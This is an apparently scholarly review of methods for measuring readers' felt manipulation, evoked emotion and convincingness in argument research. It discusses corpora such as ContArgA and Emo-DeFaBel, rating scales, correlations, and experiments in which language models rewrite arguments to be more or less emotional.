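Asking more questions also takes more of people's time. A ContArgA survey already took 22.5 minutes on average for two arguments, and replacing its single question with six would have required 20,000 more answers. One question is reasonable for a survey of that size, as long as researchers don't treat the answer as a precise measure of inferred intent. For a smaller study specifically about manipulation, we think it is worth asking several questions and reporting the answers separately.

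### Manipulation that nobody notices

More questions would not solve the main problem with asking people whether they have been manipulated, which is as follows:

1. Some manipulation works only if its target doesn't notice it.
2. Readers who don't notice any manipulation generally don't report feeling manipulated.
3. So when this kind of manipulation works, readers will usually give it a low rating.
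4. They will also usually give a low rating to an argument that isn't manipulative at all.
5. So a low rating may mean either that nothing manipulative happened or that the manipulation worked.

The first premise is true only of some manipulation. People often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway, so a low rating is better evidence against a guilt trip than against hidden influence. Hidden influence can also be simple. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) ran four studies to test the idea that asking people about their intentions can change their behaviour without their knowing, because the question doesn't seem manipulative. The second premise has exceptions too, since a reader may feel uneasy without being able to say why.

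The problem is worse when researchers compare arguments. Suppose 100 people read a manipulative argument. The 60 who notice the trick rate their feeling of manipulation at 4 out of 5, and the other 40 rate it at 1, so the average is 2.8. If the author disguises the trick better and only 20 people notice it, the average falls to 1.6. Anyone who relied on the ratings would think the new version was less manipulative.

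Unnoticed manipulation can also affect the correlation between felt manipulation and convincingness. If the readers who miss the trick find the argument convincing and those who notice it don't, the correlation will be negative. This doesn't show that manipulation makes the argument less convincing, because the trick may be what convinced the readers who missed it.

One can reply that the rating still measures suspicion, which matters in its own right because a suspicious person may reject good advice or stop listening. For example, a water inspector tests a family's tap and tells the parents that the water contains lead, which could damage their baby's brain if they keep giving the baby that water. She believes what she is saying and hides nothing, but one parent feels strongly manipulated because any mention of the baby seems to him like a tactic.

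His rating is accurate as a measure of suspicion but wrong about whether the inspector manipulated him. The reply therefore works only if researchers stop using the ratings to identify manipulative arguments. Even then, the rating may not always reflect suspicion, since another parent might give the same one simply because such a blunt warning left her feeling that she had no choice.

### How well readers detect manipulation

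To measure how well readers detect manipulation, researchers need texts they have already classified as manipulative or honest. Without the honest texts, a reader who calls everything manipulative would seem excellent at detecting manipulation.

The study in 12 EU countries used both manipulative and harmless items. One manipulative item was "Don't trust that economist about inflation - they were fined for reckless driving". Items like this, which discredit a person instead of answering them, averaged 4.69 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 for similar harmless items. The averages were 4.49 and 3.79 for scapegoating, and 4.48 and 3.80 for presenting material out of context. Participants could tell the two kinds apart, but the differences in ratings were small. The harmless items were rated close to the midpoint of 4, so many people seem to have been unsure about them or suspicious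 of them. The study was testing videos meant to help people resist misinformation, which may have affected the ratings.

The gap may also overstate how well people recognise manipulation itself. "Economists explain how recessions occur", one of the harmless items, is calmer than the attack on the economist and doesn't try to persuade anyone. People could rate the two differently because of their tone. A stricter test would pair each manipulative text with an equally forceful honest one, like the water inspector's warning.

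Spotting manipulation also differs from spotting falsehood. A genuine photograph and an accurate caption can mislead when they appear together. In *Misleading But Not Fake*, Maertens, Said and colleagues (2023) ran three studies with about 1,500 people in total to develop a test that measures how well people recognise manipulative online content, separately from how well they spot falsehoods. But any such test depends on the researchers' judgement of which items are manipulative, so it can include only manipulation that they recognise themselves.

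## How evoked emotion is recorded

No one is better placed than the reader to say whether an argument made her angry, though she may be wrong about whether it manipulated her. Research on emotion in text often concerns other people's feelings instead. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) distinguishes the emotion readers feel themselves, which is evoked emotion, from the emotion the author experienced, the emotion the author expressed, and readers' perception of the author's emotion.

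Emotional wording often doesn't make readers feel an emotion. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional language to short fallacious arguments. Annotators who checked a test sample judged that the models had increased the emotional appeal in 94 per cent of cases. Other readers then saw 1,000 arguments, 800 of them with added emotion, and answered the question "Which emotion do you feel strongest?" They named an emotion for only 51.6 per cent of the arguments. In one argument, a model had changed a claim about people who "don't like" K-pop to one about people who "hate" it. The new wording is stronger but unlikely to move many readers.

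Greschner and Klinger (2025), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, found that some German arguments contained words such as "cancer", "accident" and "explosion" but didn't frighten their readers. They suggest that the dangers were too remote, since one argument was about sharks getting cancer and another about crashing a car while driving barefoot.

A plainly worded sentence can also evoke emotion. Greschner and colleagues give the example "Ban plastic bottles, they harm the environment", which might anger a worker in the bottle industry. The anger would come from the threat to the worker's job, so a researcher who examined only the wording would miss it. Readers' feelings also vary when the wording is alarming. The five ContArgA readers of the argument linking bottled water to cancer each reported a different strongest emotion: fear, trust, anger, guilt and surprise.

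Outsiders are poor at guessing what someone felt. Bagdon and colleagues had three readers guess the author's emotions and appraisals for each of 1,440 social media posts. They scored the emotion labels with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Readers matched each other (0.57) better than they matched the author (0.47). Their guesses about appraisals were no better than always giving the average answer. Guessing what another reader feels is probably no easier, so researchers have to ask that reader.

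### Naming emotions and rating their strength

The simplest method is a yes/no question followed by a list. Greschner and Klinger asked readers whether an argument triggered an emotion in them and, if so, which of ten emotions was strongest. This is quick and lets readers say they felt nothing. But a reader who is both angry and sad has to leave one emotion out, and mild irritation gets the same label as fury. The answers also depend on the list. Readers chose interest 207 times, more than any other emotion, although the researchers class it as a cognitive evaluation. Without that option, many of these readers might have said they felt no emotion.

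ContArgA readers instead rated each of eleven emotions from 1 to 5, so their ratings can record mixed emotions. *On the Validity of the Autobiographical Emotional Memory Task for Emotion Induction* explains why this matters. In the experiments it discusses, people write about a memory to bring back an emotion, and researchers commonly check only the emotion they intended. If a frightening memory also makes people angry, the researchers may attribute an effect of anger to fear. However, rating every emotion takes longer and risks a floor effect, since most ratings are low (the average in ContArgA was 1.61).

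Chen and Eger had readers compare two texts and say which "evokes stronger emotions in you", with ties allowed. Readers compared the original and rewritten versions of an argument with the same third argument rather than with each other, because Chen and Eger wanted to limit the influence of readers' beliefs about whether emotion should make an argument convincing. As with convincingness, comparisons don't show whether either text was moving at all. They also don't show which emotion a reader felt, since a reader infuriated by text A and a reader delighted by it will both choose it over a dull text B.

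### Valence, arousal and appraisal

Researchers can measure valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of picture scales. *Viewing Loved Faces Inhibits Defense Reactions* describes a version in which each scale shows five human figures and gives a score from 1 to 9. The figures' faces run from sad to happy for valence, and their bodies from relaxed to excited for arousal.

Valence and arousal scales can't distinguish every emotion, however. *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?* induced pride in some participants and awe in others. Each group reported more of the intended emotion, but their valence and arousal ratings did not differ significantly.

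Appraisal questions can distinguish between readers who name the same emotion, such as the two who said the argument about stay-at-home fathers made them sad. ContArgA readers rated fifteen statements, such as "I feel the urge to immediately respond to the argument". Other statements were about whether the argument had bad consequences for the reader or clashed with the reader's ideals.

Rating fifteen statements takes time, and some are hard to apply. Bagdon and colleagues ask how sudden it is to read a news article about a bombing. The bombing was sudden, but reading about it may not have been. Two people who reacted in the same way will give different ratings if they interpret the question differently.

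### Skin, faces and brains

When the body's "fight or flight" system becomes active, people sweat slightly and their skin conducts electricity better. Electrodes on the palm, fingers or foot can record this from moment to moment. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* (Winkler and Appel, 2024) describes skin conductance as a reliable measure of arousal that people can't control, but one that doesn't reveal which emotion they feel. It also responds to novelty, deep breathing and the expectation of a task. About 10 per cent of people show no variation.

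People also read at different speeds, so a peak after ten seconds may come at the word "cancer" for one reader and three sentences later for another. Researchers can show the text in segments and record when each reader moves on, but this makes reading less natural.

Facial coding breaks expressions into 46 small movements, such as wrinkling the nose, which software can now detect on video. Winkler and Appel report that the software recognises joy most accurately and does worse with anger, fear and sadness, especially when expressions are spontaneous. People who look angry may just be concentrating, which is a serious weakness of the method when they are trying to follow an argument.

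*The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* reviews 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, 29 of which didn't check the facial coding against any other measure of emotion. Adding a second measure can interfere with the coding, though. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, valence scores from facial-analysis software matched people's own ratings less well when electrodes covered part of the face.

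Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Winkler and Appel leave brain measures out of their guide because most media researchers lack the equipment and training. They also warn that bodily and facial measures don't directly assess what a person experiences. According to *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, the evidence that bodily responses and self-reports strongly agree is mixed. If Anna's skin conductance jumps at the word "cancer" but she says she felt nothing, the jump doesn't prove that she felt something.

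### Why intensity is not arousal

Sadness can be as intense as anger but lower in arousal. In *How employees respond to customer anger and sadness*, participants rated a customer's sadness (5.36 on average) and anger (5.13) as similarly intense. They were rating emotions that someone else displayed, but the distinction between intensity and arousal also applies to what readers feel.

Suppose a researcher writes two emotional versions of a dry argument against plastic bottles. One describes a seabird starving with a stomach full of plastic, and the other accuses bottle companies of laughing at the public.

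| Version | Intensity (1 to 5) | Arousal (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 4 |
| Seabird | 4 | 3 |
| Accusation | 4 | 7 |

Both emotional versions double the intensity, but the one about the seabird lowers arousal. If readers find both more convincing than the dry version, higher arousal can't fully explain why. A researcher who measured only intensity might wrongly conclude that arousal persuades people.

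Chen and Eger define emotional intensity as the overall strength of readers' emotions, whatever those emotions are. Their experiment can therefore test whether more moving wording affects convincingness, but it can't test the effect of arousal, which is how calm or activated a reader feels. That would require texts that differ in how much they activate readers, and a measure to confirm the difference. ContArgA's appraisals don't provide this measure because they cover pleasantness but not arousal.

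### How questions change the answers

Asking people about an emotion can change its effects. Much of the evidence comes from research on manipulation checks, which are questions that test whether an experimental treatment (the "manipulation") worked, such as whether a sad film made people sad. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes an experiment in which sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives. The effect disappeared if they first answered questions about their feelings, perhaps because this led them to connect the sorrow with its actual cause.

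Similarly, if Anna first reports that the bottled-water argument frightened her, she may realise that the fear has more to do with her father's death than with the argument, and set it aside when she rates convincingness. But Hauser and colleagues note that asking about a feeling can also strengthen it, as when a hostility questionnaire turns vague annoyance into anger.

Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult maths task designed to cause anger or shame, and asked half of them to report their emotions throughout. Reporting changed cardiovascular responses in the anger condition but made no significant difference in the shame condition, so the effect of reporting may depend on the emotion.

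The order and layout of questions can also affect answers, and *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that opinions are more vulnerable to this than facts. In an experiment it cites, annotators found offensive language in 40.0 per cent of tweets when that question was on the same screen as one about hate speech, and in 33.8 per cent under one of the other arrangements. However, *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) found only small order effects in a Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions.

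A question about manipulation seems especially likely to affect the rating that follows. Asked whether he feels manipulated, Ben may look back over the argument, notice "even cancer" and decide that it is less convincing than he thought. If other readers do the same, the correlation between the two ratings would be more negative than if they had rated convincingness first. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which half of the readers answer the manipulation question first and half second, so the size of this effect is unknown.

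Questions can also create demand effects, in which participants guess what a study is about and adjust their answers to fit. The ContArgA survey asked people about their current emotional state before they read any argument, which may have led some to look for a feeling to report. Background questions can shift ratings even if nobody guesses the hypothesis. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), participants prompted to draw on their lived experience gave higher average harm ratings than a control group (3.12 against 2.78).

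Asking about convincingness first seems safest, but it fully protects only the rating of the first argument, because after that readers know which questions are coming. Greschner and Klinger's participants rated five arguments per survey, and Chen and Eger's judged at least twenty pairs. Earlier texts can also influence later ratings. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts, and the paper cites similar sequence effects in ratings of emotional intensity.

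Randomising the order of questions and arguments lets researchers estimate these influences, though it doesn't remove them. Few researchers randomise the position of manipulation checks. Hauser and colleagues found 204 psychology articles with such checks, and 180 of them used verbal questions without varying where the questions appeared.

### Agreement on emotions, and what averaging discards

Readers agree even less about emotions than about many other qualities of arguments. Some of the reasons also apply to expressed emotion, which *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) studies in Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Fleiss' kappa in the table is a version of kappa for more than two readers.

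| Study | What people labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Greschner and Klinger | Emotion felt | Krippendorff's alpha 0.04 |
| Greschner and colleagues | Strongest emotion felt | Fleiss' kappa 0.17 |
| Chen and colleagues | Strongest emotion felt | Cohen's kappa −0.005 to 0.139 |
| Öhman and colleagues | Emotions expressed | Krippendorff's alpha 0.09 to 0.28 |

In Greschner and Klinger's data, no two readers of the same argument both reported fear. As with convincingness, readers seem to agree more when they compare texts. Chen and Eger report alphas of 0.352 to 0.729 for which text was more moving, but only for the annotators who agreed most.

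Part of the disagreement is about where one emotion ends and another begins. Two of Öhman and colleagues' annotators put the same emotion first for only 42 per cent of passages, but shared at least one emotion for 62 per cent. When one chose anger, the other was 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose disgust. People can also disagree about whether an emotion is present or only about how strong it is. In a second dataset, annotators disagreed much more about whether fear was present than about whether anger was, while disagreement about strength was similar across emotions.

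An average can hide such differences. If five readers all rate their fear at 2, the average is 2. The average is also 2 if their ratings are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5, even though the argument badly frightened one of them.

Majority votes can discard even more. To test language models, Greschner and Klinger counted an argument as evoking no emotion unless at least two of its three readers reported the same one. An argument that mRNA vaccines permanently alter our DNA was counted as evoking none because its readers reported interest, disgust and surprise.

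Averaging also loses the link between each reader's emotion and that reader's other answers. Suppose the five readers with fear ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5 give an average convincingness rating of 2.6. The reader who rated fear at 5 may have been the only one the argument convinced, or the one who rejected it most firmly, and both averages would be the same either way.

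## What the ratings show when the same readers give them

ContArgA contains five readers' answers about each of its 800 arguments, or 4,000 sets of answers in total. Because it keeps each person's answers together, researchers can check whether the readers who found an argument frightening also found it convincing.

### Inside ContArgA

Greschner and colleagues took their arguments from the collections of Habernal and Gurevych and of IBM's researchers. The 39 topics range from nuclear weapons to whether television is better than books, and each has equal numbers of arguments for and against. Greschner's team dropped any text that gave no reason for its claim or hinted at who wrote it, for example by starting "As a woman". The arguments average 1.7 sentences.

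Participants gave their stance before and after an argument by saying how far they agreed with a proposal, such as ending mandatory retirement. The researchers varied whether the speaker at the imagined town-hall meeting was old or young, and a man or a woman. Participants rated eleven emotions, fifteen appraisals, convincingness and felt manipulation, and described the speaker they had pictured. Between the two arguments in a survey, they made up one of their own, which the researchers hoped would keep them involved.

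One speaker argues that fair competition for a limited number of jobs requires mandatory retirement, because people "simply can't compete with others" at work past a certain age. Five readers reacted as follows.

| Strongest emotion | Convincingness |
|---|---|
| Guilt | 4 |
| Relief | 3 |
| Sadness | 2 |
| Disgust | 1 |
| Surprise | 1 |

The guilty reader may have been an older worker who felt she was standing in someone's way, and the disgusted one may have objected to age discrimination, but these are guesses.

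Disagreement like this is typical of the corpus, where Krippendorff's alpha for convincingness is only 0.06. The researchers expected low agreement because they wanted to record how people differ on divisive topics.

### Trust, anger and fear

These are some of the correlations with convincingness across all the readings.

| Rating | Correlation with convincingness |
|---|---|
| Interest | 0.69 |
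| Trust | 0.58 |
| Argument is pleasant | 0.58 |
| Relief | 0.51 |
| Pride | 0.47 |
| Joy | 0.45 |
| Argument is familiar | 0.34 |
| Guilt | 0.11 |
| Fear | 0.01 |
| Shame | −0.05 |
| Surprise | −0.09 |
| Felt manipulation | −0.10 |
| Sadness | −0.13 |
| Anger | −0.22 |
| Disgust | −0.23 |
| Boredom | −0.49 |
| Argument's statements violate laws or social norms | −0.50 |

Readers who felt more trust, relief, pride or joy found arguments more convincing, and those who felt more anger or disgust found them less convincing. But the positive emotions matter much more. Trust accounts for about 34 per cent of the variation in convincingness, and anger for about 5 per cent.

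Part of the reason is that anger is highest among readers who rated an argument 1 for convincingness, drops among those who rated it 2, and stays moderate up to 5. Disgust follows the same pattern. Anger seems to distinguish readers who reject an argument outright from everyone else, but it is a poor guide to whether the others found the argument weak or strong. Trust, by contrast, rises almost linearly with convincingness.

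The correlation for fear is practically zero, which Greschner and colleagues contrast with earlier work by Dillard and Anderson suggesting that fear makes messages more convincing. Fear may still have made a difference in ContArgA. It was the strongest emotion in only 90 readings, against 709 for trust, so the corpus has little data on frightened readers. Fear may also have drawn some readers towards an argument and put others off.

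The bottled-water argument shows how far individuals can depart from the overall pattern. The reader who felt mainly fear rated it 4, while the reader whose strongest emotion was trust rated it 1. The second reader may have felt little trust, since the strongest of eleven emotions can still be weak. For example, someone who rates trust at 2 and the other ten at 1 has trust as her strongest emotion.

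The researchers single out familiarity among the appraisals. Readers may accept an argument more easily if they have heard it before. But people probably also hear arguments for their own side more often, so a high familiarity rating could partly reflect that the reader already agreed.

The ratings of negative consequences show an unexpected pattern. Readers who said that an argument had negative consequences for them found it slightly more convincing (0.22), and this appraisal was higher on average with joy (2.2) than with anger (1.6). Perhaps some readers were thinking of the dangers an argument warned about, but that would hardly explain the higher average with joy. Until someone explains this pattern, it seems unwise to draw conclusions from this item.

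### A correlation of −0.10

People who felt more manipulated were slightly less convinced, with a correlation of −0.10 (an appendix to the paper gives −0.08). Felt manipulation accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in convincingness, compared with 24 per cent for boredom.

The correlation is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one this large if the two ratings were unrelated. With 4,000 readings, even a very weak correlation can be significant, as the −0.05 for shame was. The typical chance error in a correlation near zero is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of readings, or 0.016 here. The real margin of error is probably somewhat wider, because one person could supply about eighty readings, so the readings are not fully independent.

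The correlation is weak partly because the answers are unreliable. But the same convincingness ratings correlate at 0.69 with interest, so the ratings of felt manipulation would have to be very unreliable for this to be the main explanation. The town-hall setting may matter more. Participants knew only the speaker's age and sex. Asked what had been important for their emotion, they rated the speaker's identity 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the argument and 3.1 for who they were themselves. It is hard to suspect strangers of ulterior motives without knowing what they stand to gain, so the correlation might be much stronger for a politician or a salesman.

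The figure also combines two questions. One is whether arguments that make people feel more manipulated are less convincing, and the other is whether, of two people who read the same argument, the one who feels more manipulated is less convinced. The answers could differ, and a single correlation across all readings doesn't separate them. Comparing each reader only with the other four who read the same argument would help answer the second question.

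Greschner and colleagues left a closer analysis for later, adding only that felt manipulation was associated with lower convincingness in their preliminary studies. No such analysis seems to have appeared. The project's web page, the University of Bamberg's *Das Wechselspiel zwischen Emotionen und Überzeugungskraft im Argument Mining für NLP (EMCONA)*, lists no publication with felt manipulation in its title. The original paper also doesn't report how felt manipulation correlates with any emotion.

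The other two correlations don't determine the missing figure. Convincingness correlates at 0.58 with trust and at −0.10 with felt manipulation, so the correlation between trust and felt manipulation could be anywhere from −0.87 to +0.75. Trusting readers might feel much less manipulated than others, or much more. The corpus is public, so anyone can calculate the actual correlation from it.

### The same emotions in German

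Greschner and Klinger had already found a similar pattern for emotions in an earlier corpus, Emo-DeFaBel. It contains 300 German arguments, each rated by three readers. The arguments come from a project in which people wrote texts to persuade others of a given factual statement, for instance that camels store fat in their humps. Readers reported their emotions, how far they agreed with the statement, how much they knew about the subject and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how convincing the argument was. They tended to rate arguments as more convincing when they felt joy or pride and less convincing when they felt anger.

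Few people have a personal stake in a topic like a camel's hump, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the divisive political and moral questions that make up much of ContArgA. The pattern also appears in another language and with a different way of recording emotion. But the same research group built both corpora, and in both, readers judged the argument and reported their feelings in a single survey, so any weakness in that approach would affect both results. Emo-DeFaBel can't be used to check the weak correlation for felt manipulation, because its readers weren't asked whether they felt manipulated. Its list of emotions also left out trust, the emotion most closely related to convincingness in ContArgA.

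### Emotion names or appraisals?

In *Categorical Emotions or Appraisals*, Greschner and colleagues tested whether appraisals are better than emotion names at predicting how convincing a reader will find an argument.

Three language models predicted individual readers' convincingness ratings for arguments from ContArgA. They then predicted the ratings again with extra information about each reader, either her strongest emotion or all fifteen of her appraisal ratings. The table shows how well the predictions matched the readers' actual ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the ratings rather than their size.

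| Information given to the model | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument only | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Argument and strongest emotion | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Argument and appraisals | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Adding the emotion improved every model's predictions. Adding the appraisals helped Mistral and Llama more, but made Gemma's predictions worse than with no extra information. Averaged over the three models, the emotion did slightly better than the appraisals (0.38 against 0.36). The researchers' claim that appraisals "consistently outperform" emotion categories is therefore too strong. The comparison was also uneven, because the emotion was given as one word and the appraisals as fifteen numbers.

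The models' poor use of the ratings is a bigger problem. Across the corpus, readers' pleasantness ratings alone correlate with their convincingness ratings at 0.58. Llama's predictions reached only 0.42, even though it was given the pleasantness rating, the argument and fourteen other appraisals. The two figures are different kinds of correlation, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Predicting convincingness from pleasantness alone would probably have beaten all three models. The experiment therefore measures how well these models use appraisals at least as much as how informative appraisals are. A fairer test would be to fit a formula that weights each rating to best predict convincingness, then test it on readings it wasn't fitted to.

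The researchers also had the models themselves guess the emotion or the appraisals while predicting convincingness, reasoning that emotions and convincingness might affect each other. Only Llama's predictions improved, and not by much. This is unsurprising, because the models' guesses about appraisals had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with what readers had reported. Even a large improvement would not have shown which came first in readers' minds, the emotion or the sense of being convinced, because the models produced both answers together.

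### Prior agreement

These correlations may not be effects of emotion. Greschner and colleagues suggest in their abstract that a bottle worker's fear of losing a job makes an argument for banning plastic bottles less convincing, "presumably independent of its content". They may be right, but the worker probably opposed the ban before the speaker began, and this opposition could make the argument seem unconvincing even if fear contributed nothing.

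Prior agreement could explain the correlation with felt manipulation in the same way. Suppose Ben already wants to ban plastic bottles. He is likely to find an argument for the ban convincing, enjoy hearing it, and see no reason to suspect the speaker. His neighbour, who thinks the ban is absurd, finds the same argument weak and irritating and questions the speaker's motives. The neighbour's opposition to the ban could account for both his ratings, even if feeling manipulated didn't make him less convinced.

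Here are eight invented readers, with convincingness first and felt manipulation second in each pair.

| Prior view | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the conclusion | 5 and 1, 5 and 3, 3 and 1, 3 and 3 |
| Disagrees with the conclusion | 3 and 3, 3 and 5, 1 and 3, 1 and 5 |

The correlation between convincingness and felt manipulation is −0.5 across all eight readers but zero within each row, so the negative correlation comes entirely from the difference between the rows. Among those who agree, for example, felt manipulation averages 2 both for the readers who rated convincingness at 5 and for those who rated it at 3.

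Real readers agree to different degrees, so researchers use a partial correlation instead of sorting people into two groups. It estimates how strongly two ratings would be correlated among people with the same level of prior agreement, assuming straight-line relationships. If C is convincingness, M is felt manipulation, A is prior agreement and r(CM) is the ordinary correlation between C and M, then

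partial correlation = (r(CM) − r(CA) × r(MA)) / √((1 − r(CA)²) × (1 − r(MA)²)).

Suppose convincingness and felt manipulation correlate at −0.2, and prior agreement correlates at 0.5 with convincingness and −0.4 with felt manipulation. The product of the last two correlations is also −0.2, so the numerator of the partial correlation is −0.2 − (−0.2) = 0. The two ratings are therefore uncorrelated once prior agreement is held constant.

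Prior agreement could explain ContArgA's correlation of −0.10 even more easily. Controlling for it would reduce the correlation to zero if prior agreement correlated at 0.5 with convincingness and only −0.2 with felt manipulation. If the second figure were −0.4, as in the example, the partial correlation would be +0.13, meaning that among people who already agreed with the conclusion equally, those who felt more manipulated would be slightly more convinced.

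Controlling for a third factor can also make a relationship stronger. For example, readers may find a more forceful argument both more convincing and more manipulative. If forcefulness correlated at 0.4 with both ratings, it would partly hide a negative relationship between them, and a correlation of −0.10 would become a partial correlation of −0.31 after controlling for forcefulness.

Prior agreement probably matters. Greschner and colleagues cite a study by Durmus and Cardie in which readers' prior beliefs were more important for predicting convincingness than the language of the arguments. Researchers could calculate the partial correlation from ContArgA, because participants stated their views before reading. They would have to reverse the scale for half of the arguments, since someone who strongly favours ending mandatory retirement agrees with the arguments for that proposal and disagrees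 with those against it. They shouldn't use the views participants stated afterwards, because the argument may have changed them.

However, a single question about a proposal measures agreement imperfectly. Suppose agreement fully explains the correlation of −0.2 in the earlier example, but answers to the question have a reliability of 0.64. The partial correlation would then be about −0.08 instead of zero. A correlation that small after adjusting for stance could therefore be due to agreement that the question didn't measure.

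### When conviction comes first

Even a perfect measure of prior agreement wouldn't show which rating influences the other, because the formula gives the same result in either direction. A nurse who reads the false argument in Emo-DeFaBel about mRNA vaccines and DNA might get angry because she finds it so unconvincing. Being convinced can also cause positive emotions, as when a worried father feels relieved because an argument has persuaded him that a vaccine is safe.

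Trusting an argument is close to believing it, so the correlation of 0.58 for trust may partly come from asking people nearly the same question twice. The same could be true of interest, since a reader may call an argument interesting because she thinks it is good.

Readers may also decide how manipulated they feel after deciding whether they are convinced. In *Says Who?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) studied how ContArgA readers pictured the speaker. The more convincing readers found an argument, the more agreeable (0.39), conscientious (0.22) and well educated (0.20) they imagined the speaker to be, though they had little information about the speaker. Two readers of the same argument could picture the speaker very differently, one as "well-educated" and another as "naive".

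Weber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. A convinced reader who thinks better of the speaker's character might assume the speaker's motives are honest, and so report feeling less manipulated. The influence could equally run the other way, if readers who picture a kind and careful speaker give the argument a fairer hearing.

Prior agreement may also be a factor here. When readers were on the same side as the argument, their own agreeableness correlated at 0.20 with the agreeableness they imagined in the speaker, compared with 0.07 when they were on the other side. People seem to picture a speaker who agrees with them as someone like themselves, which would give them less reason for suspicion before they have weighed the argument.

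Correlations between answers from one survey can't show which of these explanations is right. A better test is to rewrite an argument to change how much emotion it evokes but not its meaning, then see whether readers find it more or less convincing, as Chen and Eger did.

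## Whether stronger emotion makes an argument more convincing

People who want to persuade others tend to use more emotional words, even when this might make them less persuasive. Chen and Eger tested whether stronger emotion makes arguments more convincing by having arguments rewritten to be more or less moving.

### Rewriting an argument

They assembled 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five collections. Three contain parliamentary speeches: British debates on bills about animals and families; British debates on war, refugees and migration; and German debates on similar subjects. The fourth contains the online debate posts that Wachsmuth's experts scored, and the fifth, Emo-DeFaBel, contains German arguments for factual statements. Both arguments in a pair take the same side, but the researchers expected only one to evoke emotion.

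GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote a less emotional version of the moving argument and a more emotional version of the plain one. Its instructions were to rephrase the text while keeping a similar style and length. If an automatic check didn't give the new version the intended classification, GPT-4o tried again, for up to five rounds.

Readers compared the arguments in four combinations.

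| Left | Right | Change from the original pair |
|---|---|---|
| Moving argument | Plain argument | None |
| Toned-down version | Plain argument | Left is less moving |
| Moving argument | Heightened version | Right is more moving |
| Toned-down version | Heightened version | Both |

In each of the last three rows, the left argument has lost some or all of its emotional advantage. If emotion makes arguments more convincing, readers should shift towards the argument on the right. Chen and Eger count such a shift as positive, a shift towards the left as negative, and an unchanged ranking as consistent.

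One pair of arguments concerned a bill to make abducting cats and dogs a specific offence. The first speaker protested that the law treated stealing a beloved pet like stealing a phone. The second gave figures, including more than 12,000 dog thefts between 2018 and 2022. Suppose Ben finds the protest more convincing than the figures. He then rates a toned-down protest and the original figures as equally convincing, which is a positive shift. He still prefers the original protest to a more emotional version of the figures, so that judgment is consistent. But he prefers the more emotional version of the figures to the toned-down protest, which is another positive shift.

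The rate for each category is

rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all n original pairs, of (comparisons in that category / 3).

Of Ben's three answers for this pair, two are positive shifts and one is consistent. If he never changes his ranking for a second pair, his positivity rate over the two pairs is (2/3 + 0)/2, or 33 per cent, and his consistency rate is (1/3 + 1)/2, or 67 per cent.

Five people judged each combination. Rankings stayed the same in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. In the parliamentary debates, positive shifts were more common than negative ones by an average of 8 percentage points. In the online posts, the two were about equally common, at around 18 per cent each. In Emo-DeFaBel, negative shifts were more common, at 30 per cent compared with 14 per cent for positive shifts.

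### What a changed ranking shows

A ranking can stay the same even if one argument has become much less convincing, so the rankings don't show that emotion makes no difference more than half the time. Suppose Ben would rate the protest at 5, the toned-down protest at 3 and the figures at 2. Removing the emotion lowers the protest's rating by two points, but he still ranks it first. Ratings of single arguments can reveal a drop like this. Chen and Eger added a check with Likert ratings to the revised version of their paper, and report that their observations held up.

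Rankings can also change for reasons other than emotion. Some readers would answer differently if they saw exactly the same pair twice, particularly if they found the two arguments about equally good. The experiment didn't have readers judge an unchanged pair again, so we can't tell how many of the changes happened for this reason.

Random wavering should produce as many positive shifts as negative ones, because a reader who wavers between preferring the protest and calling a tie is equally likely to give those answers in either order. Wavering therefore inflates both rates but not the gap between them, so the gap is the best evidence in the experiment. The equal rates for the online posts could come entirely from wavering, or emotion could have helped some arguments and harmed others. The 16-point gap for Emo-DeFaBel is much harder to explain by chance.

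Random error can't explain the gaps, but changes in content might. Three crowd workers each compared 50 rewritten arguments with their originals and rated the similarity at 4.5 out of 5 on average. A 4 means the same claims with minor differences, and a 5 means identical content in a different style or tone. Small losses of content were therefore fairly common, and even small losses can affect how convincing an argument is.

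In both of the paper's worked examples, the two versions differ in information as well as emotion. Chen and Eger illustrate a positive effect of emotion with a speech about British support for Ukrainians. The original says that one association has received millions in donations, while the toned-down version mentions only "financial contributions". They illustrate a negative effect with an argument that sharks can get cancer. The plain version reports that scientists have already found cancer in sharks, while the heightened version omits this finding and laments the fate of the "kings of the oceans". A reader who preferred the plain version may have done so because it included the evidence rather than because they disliked the emotion in the other.

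### Did the rewriting move anyone?

Readers also chose the more moving text in each combination. Chen and Eger turned the majority choices into best-worst scores, which run from −1 to +1. The table shows how much rewriting changed those scores.

| Collection | Fall after toning down | Rise after heightening |
|---|---|---|
| British debates on bills | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| British debates on war and refugees | 0.36 | 0.32 |
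| German debates on war and refugees | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Online posts | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Emo-DeFaBel | 0.08 | 0.68 |

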